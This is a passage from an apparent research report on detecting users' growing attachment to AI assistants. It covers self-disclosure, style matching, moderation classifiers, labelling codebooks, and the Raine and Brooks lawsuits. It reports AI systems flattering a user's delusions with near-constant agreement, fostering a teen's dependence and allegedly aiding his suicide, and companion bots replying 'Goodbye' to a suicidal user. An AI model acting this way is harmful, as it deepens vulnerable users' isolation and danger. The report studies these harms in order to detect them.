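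Human labellers can do better. In Pineda and colleagues' study, two people sorted utterances into no, low and high disclosure and reached a kappa of 0.90 after discussing their disagreements. When the researchers added ChatGPT-5 as a third rater with the same instructions, agreement fell to 0.73. This suggests the model applied the categories somewhat differently from the two people.

Even a correct disclosure score can mislead, because people disclose for many reasons. Someone who wants help with a divorce petition has to describe the divorce. A user whose assistant has no memory may explain the same illness in every session, and a program that counts each explanation as new will make it look as if the user keeps revealing more.

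A user may also disclose something because the assistant asked, or because its reply to an earlier disclosure invited another. Pineda and colleagues therefore labelled each utterance as prompted or unprompted. Message 6 is unprompted, so it is a stronger cue than the same words would be in answer to "How have you been feeling about work?"

In *Not such fast friends?*, Leckfor, Wood and colleagues (2025) repeated the closeness tasks with 286 pairs of strangers, some face to face and some by text message. Personal topics raised closeness by similar amounts in both, from 2.74 to 3.25 in person and from 2.48 to 2.89 by text. But people reported revealing less when they texted, averaging 4.95 on a nine-point scale against 5.96 in person. This may be because all the pairs had 36 minutes and typing is slower than talking.

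Jiang, Bazarova and Hancock, in *From Perception to Behavior*, had predicted an effect in the opposite direction. They expected a disclosure to seem more intimate in text than in person, and so to draw a more intimate answer. Both effects could be real, since one concerns how much people end up revealing and the other how they react to what they read. In either case, a user who switches from typing to voice may seem more open or more guarded with no change in the relationship.

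### Style matching

Two people absorbed in a conversation often begin to use small grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "and" more similarly. Molly Ireland and colleagues studied this in transcripts of speed dates in *Language Style Matching Predicts Relationship Initiation and Stability* (2011). Pairs with above-average matching were nearly four times as likely as the others to both want further contact. The researchers then measured matching in the instant messages of 86 couples. Three months later, about three-quarters of the couples with high matching were still together, compared with just over half of the rest. These are correlations, so the matching may have resulted from how well the couples were getting on.

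The score for one category of word is

1 − |a − b| / (a + b + 0.0001)

where a and b are the percentages of each speaker's words that fall in the category. If articles make up 10% of one person's words and 8% of the other's, the score is 1 − 2 / 18.0001, or 0.889. Identical rates give 1. The 0.0001 only prevents division by zero when neither speaker uses the category. Ireland and colleagues averaged the scores for nine categories, among them articles, prepositions and personal pronouns.

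The formula is unreliable for short messages. Message 7, "Put these references in alphabetical order", has six words and no article. The score for articles is almost exactly 0 if they make up 8% of the words in the reply, and 1 if the reply has none. A detector would have to pool many messages to get a meaningful result, and the museum user writes only twelve in a month.

Style matching has causes other than liking. Kate Niederhoffer and James Pennebaker argued in 2002 that it reflects how engaged two people are with each other, so opponents in an argument may match as closely as friends do. Shared subject matter can also cause matching, because two people discussing a legal contract will both write in a somewhat legal style.

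The most serious problem with measuring style matching in an assistant is that it imitates the user. A language model generates each word from the text before it, including the user's messages, so it can easily pick up the user's style. Suppose that articles stay at 10% of the user's words throughout a relationship, while the assistant's rate climbs from 5% to 9%. The matching score rises from 0.667 to 0.947, although the user's rate hasn't changed. In the museum conversation, the first reply is 96 words of the user's own paragraph, so a high score there would mostly come from comparing the user's writing with itself.

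The formula is symmetrical, so it can't show whose style changed. To find out, a detector could compare the user's recent messages with their earlier ones and check whether the user's style had moved towards the one the assistant normally uses with other people. It would also have to exclude any text the assistant was editing. The result would be better evidence, but still weak, since people may pick up an assistant's habits just by reading a lot of its prose.

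### Names, pronouns and politeness

Many languages have two words for "you", such as "tu" and "vous" in French. Roger Brown and Albert Gilman (1960), in *The Pronouns of Power and Solidarity*, explained the choice by two relations, power and closeness. When one person has power over the other, the more powerful one says "tu" and is called "vous". Equals call each other "tu" if they are close and "vous" if they are not. When two people switch to a mutual "tu", the one of higher standing usually suggests it. This switch is one of the clearest signs a detector could use, because it happens at an identifiable moment and both speakers have to take part.

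English speakers have to use names for a similar purpose. In *Address in American English*, Brown and Marguerite Ford (1961) studied forms of address in modern American plays and a Boston business. People typically moved from titles with surnames to first names, sometimes after a period in which only the higher-ranking person used the other's first name. Close friends often went on to use several names for each other, including nicknames.

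A program can measure this by recording every name that either party uses, when it first appears and whether the other party offers one in return. In the museum conversation, the user calls the assistant Robin, but the assistant never uses any name for the user. Based on Brown and Ford's pattern, a second pet name, or a nickname for the user, would be stronger evidence of drift than repeated use of "Robin".

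Names can have many mundane explanations, however. A companion app may prompt users to name the companion when they sign up, and some people find a name convenient for giving commands. Similarly, an assistant may address a French user as "tu" because the company's translators chose that form, in which case it is not evidence about that user.

Politeness is harder to interpret than names. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, in *Politeness* (1987), started from the idea that requests, criticisms and similar acts threaten the other person's "face", meaning their wish to be approved of and to be left free to act. The weight of the threat is a sum:

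W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between the speaker and the hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how much of an imposition their culture considers the act. The greater the weight, the more carefully people phrase what they want. As two people grow closer, D falls, so they can be blunter with each other.

But bluntness alone doesn't show which term has changed. If W drops from 6 to 4, the speakers may have become closer, or the request may be smaller. With an assistant, W is probably low from the first day, since the assistant has no obvious power over the user and fixing commas doesn't inconvenience it. People might say "Put these references in alphabetical order" to a tool or to an old friend. For some users, growing courtesy may be a better sign than bluntness that they have begun to treat the assistant as somebody. The museum user shows no such trend, saying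 "please" on both day 4 and day 25.

Nessa Wolfson (1988), in *The Bulge*, found that Americans treated strangers and intimates similarly when they gave compliments and made invitations. The elaborate talk, with its compliments, hedges and repeated attempts to fix a date, took place among acquaintances, colleagues and casual friends. Wolfson argued that strangers and intimates both know what their relationship is, while people in between still have to negotiate it.

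If the same holds for assistants, careful wording should increase as a user moves away from purely practical use and decrease again if the relationship becomes close. A single low reading would then fit either practical use or a close relationship, so a detector would need to check whether careful wording had risen earlier.

### Rapport and broken rules

Rapport combines several of these signs, and the mixture changes as a relationship develops. *The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates* (Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal, 1990) divides rapport into mutual attentiveness, positivity (friendliness and warmth) and coordination. Attentiveness matters throughout. Positivity matters more than coordination in early meetings but less later, so old friends can be grumpy with each other and still have excellent rapport if they are well coordinated.

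A detector with fixed weights could therefore mistake a relationship that no longer needs pleasantries for one that is cooling. The assistant's warmth is a weak signal, because most users receive it. In Oh and colleagues' study, the chatbot that made generic disclosures expressed some empathy in more than 90% of its replies, whether or not the user had just confided anything. Coordination has more room to change. A user and an assistant might come to need fewer words to agree on a task, though practice with the software would have the same effect.

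Ran Zhao, Alexandros Papangelis and Justine Cassell built a computational model of rapport in 2014, intended for virtual agents. It has three goals, namely managing face, mutual attentiveness and coordination, and links each to things people do in conversation, such as praising, disclosing and mentioning shared experiences. Breaking the rules of politeness is one of them. Strangers follow the general rules of their society because they have no others. As two people develop expectations of their own, teasing or swearing can show that the general rules no longer bind them. (Jefferson and colleagues' study of improper remarks, described earlier, rests on much the same idea.)

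In *Statistical Verification of Computational Rapport Model*, Xu and Cassell (2017) tested a simplified version of this model using recordings of twelve pairs of 12- to 15-year-olds who taught each other algebra in five weekly sessions. Half the pairs were friends and half were strangers. Observers rated rapport in each 30-second slice of video, and coders counted what the children did in it.

The original model didn't fit either group well. Rule-breaking was significantly linked to coordination among the friends but not among the strangers. Xu and Cassell got a better model for the strangers after several changes, including leaving teasing and insults out of the rule-breaking category. They made their changes after looking at the data and then tested the new models on the same data, so the improved fit is weak evidence. They had also dropped every slice with a rapport rating below 5 out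 of 7, so the results can't show what rudeness does when two people are getting on badly.

A detector faces a circular problem because the same words can mean different things between friends and between strangers. "You absolute muppet, Robin" may be affectionate from a user who is close to the assistant and irritable from one who isn't, but closeness is what the detector is meant to estimate. The user's next actions and the record of what the assistant has done would help. If the assistant has just deleted a chapter, the user is probably annoyed.

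### Other languages and cultures

Most of these measures depend on the language. English has nothing like the French switch from "vous" to "tu", while Japanese marks social relations in its verb endings as well as its forms of address. Russian and Mandarin have no articles, so style matching in those languages needs different word categories. Spanish speakers usually leave out the word for "I" because the verb form already indicates it, so a program that measures disclosure by searching for first-person pronouns would miss much of what they reveal.

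Norms for disclosure and politeness also differ between cultures. Joanna Schug, Masaki Yuki and William Maddux reported in 2010 that Americans disclosed more to their close friends than Japanese people did. They attributed this to how easily people in each society can form new relationships and leave old ones. In 1988, Yoshiko Matsumoto disputed Brown and Levinson's claim that their account of face was universal. She argued that Japanese speakers choose polite forms largely to acknowledge their place in relation to others, even when they are not imposing on anyone.

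The experiments draw on a narrow range of people. Oh and colleagues recruited English speakers in the United States through a single website, and Leckfor and colleagues studied American undergraduates, mostly women. A level of disclosure that is high for one user may be ordinary for another, so it is safer to compare users with their own past than with a general norm.

### What happens over weeks with a chatbot

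For *My Chatbot Companion* (2021), Marita Skjuve and colleagues interviewed 18 users of Replika. Most had started out of curiosity and kept the talk superficial at first. As they came to trust the chatbot, they disclosed more, and the relationship became more emotional. This is roughly what Altman and Taylor would have expected. But the study relied on users' memories, and people who had tried Replika and lost interest were unlikely to be in the sample.

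Skjuve and colleagues later followed 28 users for twelve weeks, giving them a questionnaire every two weeks, and published the results in 2023. The conversations covered a wide range of topics, but the range could narrow as the relationship matured. Depth developed in at least four ways. Some users also experienced talk about daily activities, or shared play and fantasy, as personal. These findings complicate simple detection, because a narrow range of topics might belong to a new relationship or a settled one, and a scale that gives talk about daily activities the lowest score could miss what it means to the user.

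For *Can We Be Friends with Mitsuku?*, Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis (2021) asked 118 people to talk to Mitsuku, a chatbot with mostly scripted replies, seven times over three weeks. Intimacy, attraction and other measures of the relationship fell over the sessions, and participants reported little feeling of friendship.

Differences in participants probably explain part of the disagreement. Skjuve and colleagues studied people who had chosen a companion, while Croes and Antheunis assigned one to research volunteers. Mitsuku was also much less capable in conversation than today's assistants, and its novelty may have worn off quickly. But enjoyment (though not attachment) also fell in Kirk and colleagues' trials of relationship-seeking models, so better technology doesn't entirely remove the pattern. Relationships can also change suddenly at turning points, which an average over several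 weeks would hide.

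## What classifying one message at a time catches and misses

The standard tool for screening conversations is the moderation classifier, which scores text for harmful content. It usually scores one message at a time, so it is poorly suited to tracking how a relationship changes. But providers already run such classifiers on huge numbers of messages, and a drift detector might be able to reuse the scores.

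### From message to action

A typical moderation classifier works in four steps:

1. It receives a message, sometimes with an image.
2. A trained model gives the message a score between 0 and 1 for each of several categories, such as violence and self-harm. The model has learned to do this from examples that people labelled.
3. The software compares each score with a threshold for that category.
4. If a score exceeds its threshold, the software acts. It might block the message, display a helpline number, record a flag or pass the conversation to a human reviewer.

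For example, "I'm going to smash your windows tonight" might score 0.85 for violence and 0.01 for sexual content. With both thresholds at 0.5, the software would flag it for violence only. Lowering a threshold catches more real cases but also flags more harmless messages. A company might reasonably accept many false alarms for self-harm and very few for rudeness.

Classifying one message at a time works well when all of the harm is in the message itself. A classifier can recognise a threat, for example, without the user's history. This method also takes little compute. In a conversation of 1,000 messages, it processes each message once. A classifier that reread the whole conversation whenever a message arrived would process 500,500 messages in total (1,000 × 1,001 / 2), though engineers can reduce this by saving intermediate work.

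The decisions are also easy to audit. If a user complains about a flag, a reviewer can rerun the classifier on the same message, see which score exceeded its threshold, and judge whether it should have. The reviewer doesn't need to open the rest of the conversation, which helps protect the user's privacy.

A separate classifier has another advantage in long conversations. In August 2025, OpenAI published a statement called "Helping people when they need it most", which acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, also reports this admission. It concerned the assistant's own training. ChatGPT might suggest a helpline when a user first mentions suicide, for instance, but give an unsafe answer many messages later. (404 Media has described a later study that tested chatbots'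 replies to delusions at the first message, after 50 turns and after 116.)

A classifier that receives only the latest message gives the same text the same score at turn 2,000 as at turn 2, though it may be wrong both times. In a statement quoted in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, OpenAI also conceded that harmful content can get through because "the classifier underestimates the severity of what it's seeing".

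### The museum conversation, scored

A moderation classifier would probably flag nothing in the museum conversation. It contains no threats, sex or talk of self-harm, and the most emotional message, number 6, is about work.

Suppose the provider adds a category for attachment to the assistant and sets its threshold at 0.7. The scores might look like this (they are invented):

| Message | Attachment score |
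|---|---|
| 3: names the assistant Robin | 0.15 |
| 6: confides feeling like a fraud | 0.35 |
| 9: asks whether Robin missed them | 0.45 |
| 11: cancels on Dana to talk to Robin | 0.60 |
| The other eight | Below 0.05 |

The classifier still flags nothing. With a threshold of 0.4, it would flag messages 9 and 11, but it would also flag the same joke from anyone who made it after a holiday.

A per-message classifier also gives each message the same score whatever order the messages come in. If the museum conversation ran in reverse, the user would start by cancelling an evening with Dana and end by asking only for help with a paragraph. The user would be growing less involved with the assistant, but every message would get the same score as before. Software can detect the direction of change only by comparing the scores in order.

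### Words that depend on what went before

*Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from chats with companion bots. A user writes that nobody would miss them and that they will try to end their life that night. The chatbot replies, "Goodbye." A classifier could detect the risk in the user's message, but the reply on its own is an ordinary polite word. In another example, a user says it is funny to laugh at minorities and the chatbot replies, "I totally agree."

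Both replies are harmful because of the messages they answer. Developers could handle both cases by giving the classifier the user's message along with the reply.

Other messages can't be judged without much more history. "I did what you told me to" is reassuring if the assistant had suggested a walk, but worrying if it had suggested cutting off contact with a sister. The assistant might have made the suggestion several sessions earlier.

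### Affection, grief and make-believe

Classifiers also flag messages that are harmless in context. In 2021, Thiago Dias Oliva and colleagues ran Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's sister company Jigsaw, on tweets by drag queens, white nationalists and other public figures. Many of the drag queens' accounts got higher toxicity scores than the white nationalists' did, partly because drag queens often use mock insults and reclaimed slurs in a friendly way.

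Similarly, a user who grows fond of an assistant and starts teasing it might trigger more harassment flags, and a provider could mistake the affection for hostility.

Role-play causes a similar problem. One of the violent exchanges that Chu and colleagues list begins with a user saying they have murdered the chatbot's entire family, and the chatbot replies, "You monster!" The user's message contains violent language, so the classifier is right by its own definition. But the murder is fictional, and the message is very weak evidence that anyone is in danger.

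How a moderation tool scores messages about grief depends largely on how its developers define the categories. OpenAI's tool has a general self-harm category, which includes depictions of suicide, and a separate one for a speaker's own intent to self-harm. "It's a year since my brother killed himself" could plausibly score high on the general category and low on intent. A service that acted on the general score might interrupt someone's mourning with a warning. There seem to be few published tests of moderation tools on messages about bereavement, so it is unclear how often this happens.

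### No category for a relationship

OpenAI's moderation categories cover harassment, hate, illicit activity, self-harm, sexual content and violence, but not confiding, dependence or giving up one's friends. (Researchers have since built detectors that score an assistant's replies for relational risks.) *Illusions of Intimacy* gives an idea of how much a moderation tool can still reveal about companion chats.

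Chu and colleagues collected more than 30,000 screenshots of conversations that people posted in 2022 and 2023 on Reddit forums about Replika, Character.AI and similar apps. They extracted the text with a vision model and scored it with OpenAI's moderation tool, focusing on self-harm, violence, harassment and sexual content. They treated a score above 0.5 as extreme, and by that standard 26.78% of the conversations contained extreme content.

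Chu and colleagues also used the scores to compare when each party first crossed the threshold. For sexual content, 674 users and 383 chatbots did so at the first turn, and 295 users and 458 chatbots did so at the second. They conclude that users "overwhelmingly" start such exchanges and chatbots follow. That is too strong for violence, where 662 users and 623 chatbots crossed the threshold at the first turn. It is also hard to establish from screenshots who started an exchange, because the user chooses where the screenshots begin.

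They also used GPT-4.1 to sort the chatbots' replies to extreme messages into types such as playing along and politely refusing. The chatbots apparently played along with about 60–70% of sexual and violent messages and about 45% of harassing messages. But GPT-4.1's labels were right for only 61.3% of a sample of 100 replies that two people checked, so these percentages are rough.

The moderation scores couldn't show whether anyone was becoming attached, so Chu and colleagues used a different classifier, which scores emotions such as joy, love and sadness. They found that the emotions in the chatbots' messages tended to match those in the users' messages and to rise after a user's emotional outburst. This is evidence about how companion bots respond, but a user can receive an emotionally matched reply without becoming attached to the bot.

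The median conversation in the data also had only five turns, far too few to show a relationship changing over weeks. Chu and colleagues point out that people tend to post sensational excerpts, so the 26.78% is not an estimate for companion chats in general.

### Flags that nobody acts on

A classifier can have the right categories and still have no effect. Allan Brooks, whose delusions ChatGPT reinforced in the case described earlier, spent about 300 hours in that conversation. Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later ran some of OpenAI's classifiers on the transcripts. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had developed them to study emotional well-being and released them in March 2025.

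According to the news report *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*, Adler found that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages in a sample of 200 showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique. Both measures concern the relationship between user and assistant, which the usual moderation categories do not.

Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the excessive validation, but that the signal "was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Futurism reported that OpenAI hadn't said whether it was using these classifiers on live conversations. We therefore don't know whether the classifiers flagged Brooks's conversation at the time and nobody responded, or whether nobody ran them on it until Adler did.

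The figures also lack a comparison group. Chatbots readily agree with most people, so finding out whether the classifiers could have singled Brooks out would require running them on a large sample of other users. Adler's analysis is better evidence that the classifiers could recognise ChatGPT's behaviour than that they could have identified a user in trouble.

People missed the signs as well. Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team to report serious psychological harm, and they advised him on changing the name ChatGPT used for him. After he objected, they sent him a generic message about hallucinations. ChatGPT couldn't have helped either, because it couldn't check whether the monitoring software had raised any flags. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds to distress.

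### The flag counts in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT made him psychologically dependent on it, displaced his relationships with family and friends, and helped him plan his death. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes the complaint's account of what OpenAI's monitoring recorded. The figures that follow are all allegations.

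| What the complaint alleges | Figure |
|---|---|
| Adam's mentions of suicide | 213 |
| ChatGPT's mentions of suicide | 1,275 |
| Messages flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| Flagged messages scoring above 50% | 181 |
| Flagged messages scoring above 90% | 23 |
| Flagged messages per week, December 2024 | 2–3 |
| Flagged messages per week, April 2025 | More than 20 |

If these figures are right, a rule that responded only to scores above 90% would have ignored 354 of the 377 messages, even though the weekly count rose roughly eightfold in about four months. As in the museum table, many fairly weak signals together could have revealed a change that few of them showed individually.

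The weekly count also depends on how much Adam used ChatGPT. The complaint says that by March he was spending nearly four hours a day on it, and more messages would produce more flags even if their content stayed the same. This is Schegloff's objection about denominators again, and flags per hundred messages would be a better measure. We would also need to know how often flags rise this steeply among users who come to no harm.

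The complaint also illustrates how information can end up in separate places. ChatGPT's memory allegedly recorded that Adam was 16 and had called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline". That is strong evidence about the relationship, but it falls under none of the usual moderation categories. On the day he died, Adam uploaded a photograph of preparations for his suicide. According to the complaint, the moderation tool gave it a self-harm score of 0%, despite months of conversations about suicide. The score may have been wrong because the tool lacked the conversation history, or it may have been a plain error, since a person could have recognised the danger from the photograph alone.

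Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) describes a court filing in which OpenAI argued that a full reading of Adam's chats shows ChatGPT did not cause his death. The company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it.

Both sides therefore cite message counts, but neither count can establish how the conversations affected him. OpenAI also appeals to the full chat history, which is at least the right kind of evidence. It had submitted the transcripts to the court under seal, but reported in December 2025 that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

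The case is still unresolved. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) combined it with eleven other lawsuits against OpenAI, including one by Allan Brooks, so that one judge could manage them all. OpenAI supported the move and Adam's father opposed it. The order paused all twelve cases until a new judge took over.

The proceeding has since grown. Lanier Law Firm, which is on the plaintiffs' side, put it at 19 lawsuits in its announcement *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reported in October that four more would probably join, in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

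### What single messages can still contribute

Some early research suggested that context matters less than one might expect. In *Toxicity Detection: Does Context Really Matter?* (2020), John Pavlopoulos and colleagues asked people to label the toxicity of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Some labellers saw only the comment, while others also saw the previous comment and the title of the discussion. In one experiment, the context reversed the label for about 5% of comments, making some seem more toxic and others less. The researchers also gave several classifiers the context and found no evidence that it improved their performance.

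In a 2021 paper led by Alexandros Xenos, several of the same researchers had people label 10,000 online comments with and without the preceding comment, then trained models to predict which comments people would judge differently in context. A moderation system could use such a model to check the earlier comment only when it is likely to change the judgment.

Xinchen Yu, Eduardo Blanco and Lingzi Hong got a very different result in 2022 with Reddit comments. They asked people to sort the comments into hate speech, counter-speech (replies that oppose hate) and neutral comments. Seeing the preceding comment changed people's judgments of most of them, and including it significantly improved the classifiers. The categories probably explain much of the difference from the Wikipedia study. An insult is often recognisable by itself, but counter-speech is hard to identify without knowing what it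 is countering.

Relational drift is like counter-speech in this respect, because it is a difference between later messages and earlier ones. The toxicity studies also tested very little context, usually a single earlier comment. They are good reason to keep per-message classifiers for threats and abuse, but weak evidence that a drift detector could work without the conversation history.

A drift detector can still use per-message scores by combining them. Suppose ChatGPT showed unwavering agreement in 60% of its messages to ordinary users (an invented figure, since the real one isn't known). One such message would be only about 1.4 times as likely in Brooks's conversation as in an ordinary one, so it would be weak evidence by itself. But in 200 ordinary messages, we would expect about 120 to show unwavering agreement, with a standard deviation of about 7. Brooks's sample had at least 170,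 roughly seven standard deviations more. This calculation overstates the strength of the evidence, because neighbouring messages in a conversation tend to be alike, but it shows how repetition can make a weak signal informative.

To combine scores in this way, a provider has to store them. If it stored only flags, it would have no record of the museum conversation, because no message reached the 0.7 threshold. If it stored the scores, it would have four values rising from 0.15 to 0.60 over 26 days. It would also have a lasting record of how attached each user seemed to be, which is much more sensitive than a log of blocked threats.

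## Labelling what the user does

To build or test a drift detector, researchers need conversations in which the relational cues are already marked. Annotators mark them using a codebook, a list of behaviours (called codes) with definitions, examples and rules about what to leave out. A codebook can start from earlier research or from the conversations themselves, and two studies from 2026 illustrate these approaches.

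### Starting from earlier research

Nguyen and colleagues call their codebook the Taxonomy of Relational Risks. For the part on overreliance, they screened 417 papers and kept 44. Much of this literature concerns inner states such as attachment, so they translated each state into behaviour a labeller could see in a single turn. They then merged overlapping codes and split codes that covered two things, which left 14 behaviours. In a separate search on harm in close relationships, between people and with AI, they found 35 harms, from anger to divorce.

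A harm counts only if it has a meaningful link to the AI. One man told Replika that his wife had cheated on him, and it replied by asking his name. His anger at Replika for not listening counts, but his grief about the marriage would not count on its own, because Replika did not cause it.

Five of the researchers labelled the transcripts. They first tried the codebook twice on five difficult transcripts and discussed their disagreements. Three to five of them then labelled each transcript independently, from beginning to end, giving each turn every code that applied. Afterwards they could dispute each other's labels, and they kept the labels that a majority supported.

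Before that last discussion, the median alpha was 0.78 for the harms and 0.73 for the behaviours. The codes with the lowest agreement were compulsive return to the AI (0.53) and distress after a conflict with it (0.58). Thirteen harms have no agreement score because the team confirmed no instances of them. The labellers had helped write the definitions, so outsiders using the same codebook would probably agree less with each other.

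At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations but in only 9.8% of user turns, and five conversations contained 60.7% of those turns. The ranking of the behaviours depends on whether one counts instances or conversations. Sharing one's private life had the most instances (608, in 35 conversations), while treating the AI as a genuine companion appeared in the most conversations (58, with 457 instances).

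Harm appeared in 12 conversations (10.5%), often alongside the overreliance behaviours. Some of this overlap comes from the definitions, since the behaviour "emotional dependence" and the harm "dependency" both involve relying on the AI for emotional support. The harm is supposed to apply when the reliance is excessive or reduces the user's autonomy, but one of the examples is a man who found a chatbot's advice useful and meant to come back for more. The two codes occurred together 11 times, which is weak evidence that one leads to the other.

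Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether language models could find the 14 behaviours. They ran three open models on their own machines so that the transcripts never left the team. They counted a detector as satisfactory if its F1 score for the behaviour was at least 0.70 and the average of its F1 scores for presence and absence was at least 0.80. Detectors for 12 of the 14 behaviours met this standard.

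This result is encouraging, but it needs several cautions:

- For each behaviour, they tried 24 combinations of model, prompt and settings and reported the best one, using the same examples to choose it and to score it. This makes the best scores look somewhat better than they would on new conversations.
- Several behaviours came from very few people. The detector for feeling less alone got a perfect score, but the behaviour occurred seven times in four conversations. Distress about losing the AI occurred 27 times in only two.
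- The one-to-four test sets make precision look much higher than it would be in ordinary traffic, as explained earlier.
- The models could read up to five messages after the one they were judging, which a detector working live would not have.

The two failures were compulsive return, which had one instance, and no longer needing to talk to other people, which had five. No combination detected any instance of either. Both behaviours are central to the definition of overreliance.

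### Starting from the transcripts

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Many of them came from a support group. All of the logs contained signs of delusional thinking, such as a belief that the user had discovered faster-than-light travel.

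The researchers first read samples of the logs and noted recurring patterns. With guidance from a psychiatrist on the team and from clinical questionnaires, they drew up 53 codes and cut them to 28 over several rounds. Ten apply to the user's messages and 18 to the chatbot's. Each definition includes examples that fit and examples that don't, often with the reason. For instance, "I hung myself today" does not count as an expression of suicidal intent when the user is quoting a song.

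Gemini 3 Flash labelled the messages because there were too many for people to label. It scored each message from 0 to 10 for each code, and the researchers counted a code as present if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 for the most sensitive codes and a few others. To check the labels, they took ten messages that the model had flagged for each code and ten random ones, 560 in all, and had three people judge each message.

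Kappa was 0.613 among the human labellers and 0.566 between the model and the human majority, which suggests that the model agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed with each other. Most of the model's errors were false flags, with 116 of these and eight misses. It flagged 49 of the random messages, and the human majority confirmed 19. Moore and colleagues recommend using the tool only for broad statistics or as a filter before human labelling. They followed this advice for the most serious codes, reading all 81 messages that the model had flagged for suicidal thoughts and confirming 69.

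Agreement also varied greatly by code. Human labellers reached a kappa of 0.93 on whether the user expressed isolation, 0.40 on romantic interest and 0.34 on whether the user implied that the chatbot was sentient. Each figure comes from 20 messages, so the exact values are unreliable, but the order is plausible. The isolation code requires an explicit statement such as "I have no one to talk to". Users more often imply romantic interest or a belief that the chatbot is sentient, and people can reasonably disagree about what a remark implies.

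The wording of a code can affect how a message is labelled, as message 9 in the museum conversation ("Did you miss me?") shows. Moore and colleagues' sentience code includes questions that assume the chatbot has feelings, so it would probably apply. Their code for treating the chatbot as a person also includes such questions but excludes clearly playful phrasing. A labeller who took the message as a joke could therefore apply the sentience code but not the other.

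### Romantic interest and long conversations

Moore and colleagues give two figures for how many of the 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot. In their results, they report such messages in all 19 logs, but in their recommendations they put the number of users at 15. The lower figure probably counts only users with at least five messages with this label, since their frequency table shows that 78.9% of users (15 of 19) had that many. The figure of 15 is safer to cite, because a model that tends to flag too much could easily produce one or two false labels in a log of thousands of messages.

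Their most striking finding about relationships is that romantic messages, from either side, went with conversations that lasted more than twice as long afterwards. They estimated this with a regression on individual messages:

log(messages remaining) = b₀ + b₁ × (1 if the message is romantic, otherwise 0) + b₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed) + error

More than twice as many messages remained after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages at the same relative point. This ratio is the exponential of b₁.

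The regression shows little more than that romantic messages tend to occur in long conversations. It compares messages at the same relative point, but halfway through, a 100-message conversation has 50 messages left and a 1,000-message conversation has 500. The regression therefore mostly compares long conversations with short ones, and can't show that romance keeps people talking. The result would be much the same if users took 500 messages to become attached and only then declared their love.

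Differences between people could also explain the link. Someone who is lonely or has a lot of free time might both flirt more and talk for longer. Moore and colleagues adjusted their error bars because each person contributed many messages, but this doesn't remove such differences from the estimate. The romantic code also includes role-play, and role-play stories tend to run long. Everyone in the study had reported harm, so there is no comparison with users who flirted with a chatbot without being harmed.

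The researchers acknowledge that their work shows correlations, but they conclude that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations", which is a causal claim. Testing it would take an experiment that randomly varied how the chatbot responded to romance, much as Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship.

### How much of the conversation to show

People often change their minds about a message when they see what came before it. *Graphically Speaking* (2025), a paper on detecting abuse, describes a 2021 study in which people relabelled 8,000 tweets. They judged 18% abusive when they saw each tweet alone, but 10% when they could read the thread. *Context Does Matter* (2024) found that people rating a task assistant's replies gave considerably different labels depending on how much of the dialogue they saw, and tended to agree with each other more when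 they saw more of it.

When labelling relational cues, Nguyen and colleagues' labellers had the whole transcript, while Moore and colleagues' saw three earlier messages. For message 11, where the user cancels on Dana, those three would be two messages about a table and one in which the assistant claims to have looked forward to the user's return. The labeller wouldn't see the nickname, the confidence in message 6, or the question that prompted the assistant's claim.

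But more context takes longer to read and exposes more of the user's private life. It can also bias the labeller, since someone who has just read about a cancelled evening may see attachment in the next "thank you". One remedy is to show the earlier messages but label only the last. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) takes this approach with classifiers that OpenAI developed with the MIT Media Lab. The classifier prompts mark the final message and tell the model to use the others only as context.

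Researchers then have to turn labels for messages into labels for conversations. In part of their analysis, Phang and colleagues counted a conversation as positive if any message in it was, and they warn that this produces more false positives in long conversations. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of messages, with independent errors, would wrongly flag about 10% of conversations with 10 messages and 87% of those with 200. If the same rule were applied to users, someone who talks to an assistant a lot would almost certainly be labelled as attached to it, even if they weren't. As with the flags in the Raine complaint, the share of messages flagged is a fairer measure, though it can hide a short, intense episode in a long history.

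### What to do with role-play

A user who writes "I can't live without you" to a vampire in a role-play may not feel that way. Nguyen and colleagues removed 41 of their 155 transcripts because they consisted entirely of role-play. Moore and colleagues kept role-play and wrote rules for it into a few of their codes. For example, they count romantic interest expressed in role-play, but not threats of violence. Most of their codes, including the one for suicidal thoughts, have no such rule. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of how companion chatbots respond to vulnerable users, uses a labelling model that puts heavily fictional conversations in an "other" category.

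Removing whole transcripts makes the remaining labels easier to interpret, but it can remove the start of a drift. One participant in Moore and colleagues' study was writing a screenplay with a chatbot, had it play a recurring character, and fell in love after it wrote love letters. Excluding the screenplay would hide how the attachment began. The exclusion is also hard to apply. One of the 12 conversations in which Nguyen and colleagues found harm centres on a fictional break-up.

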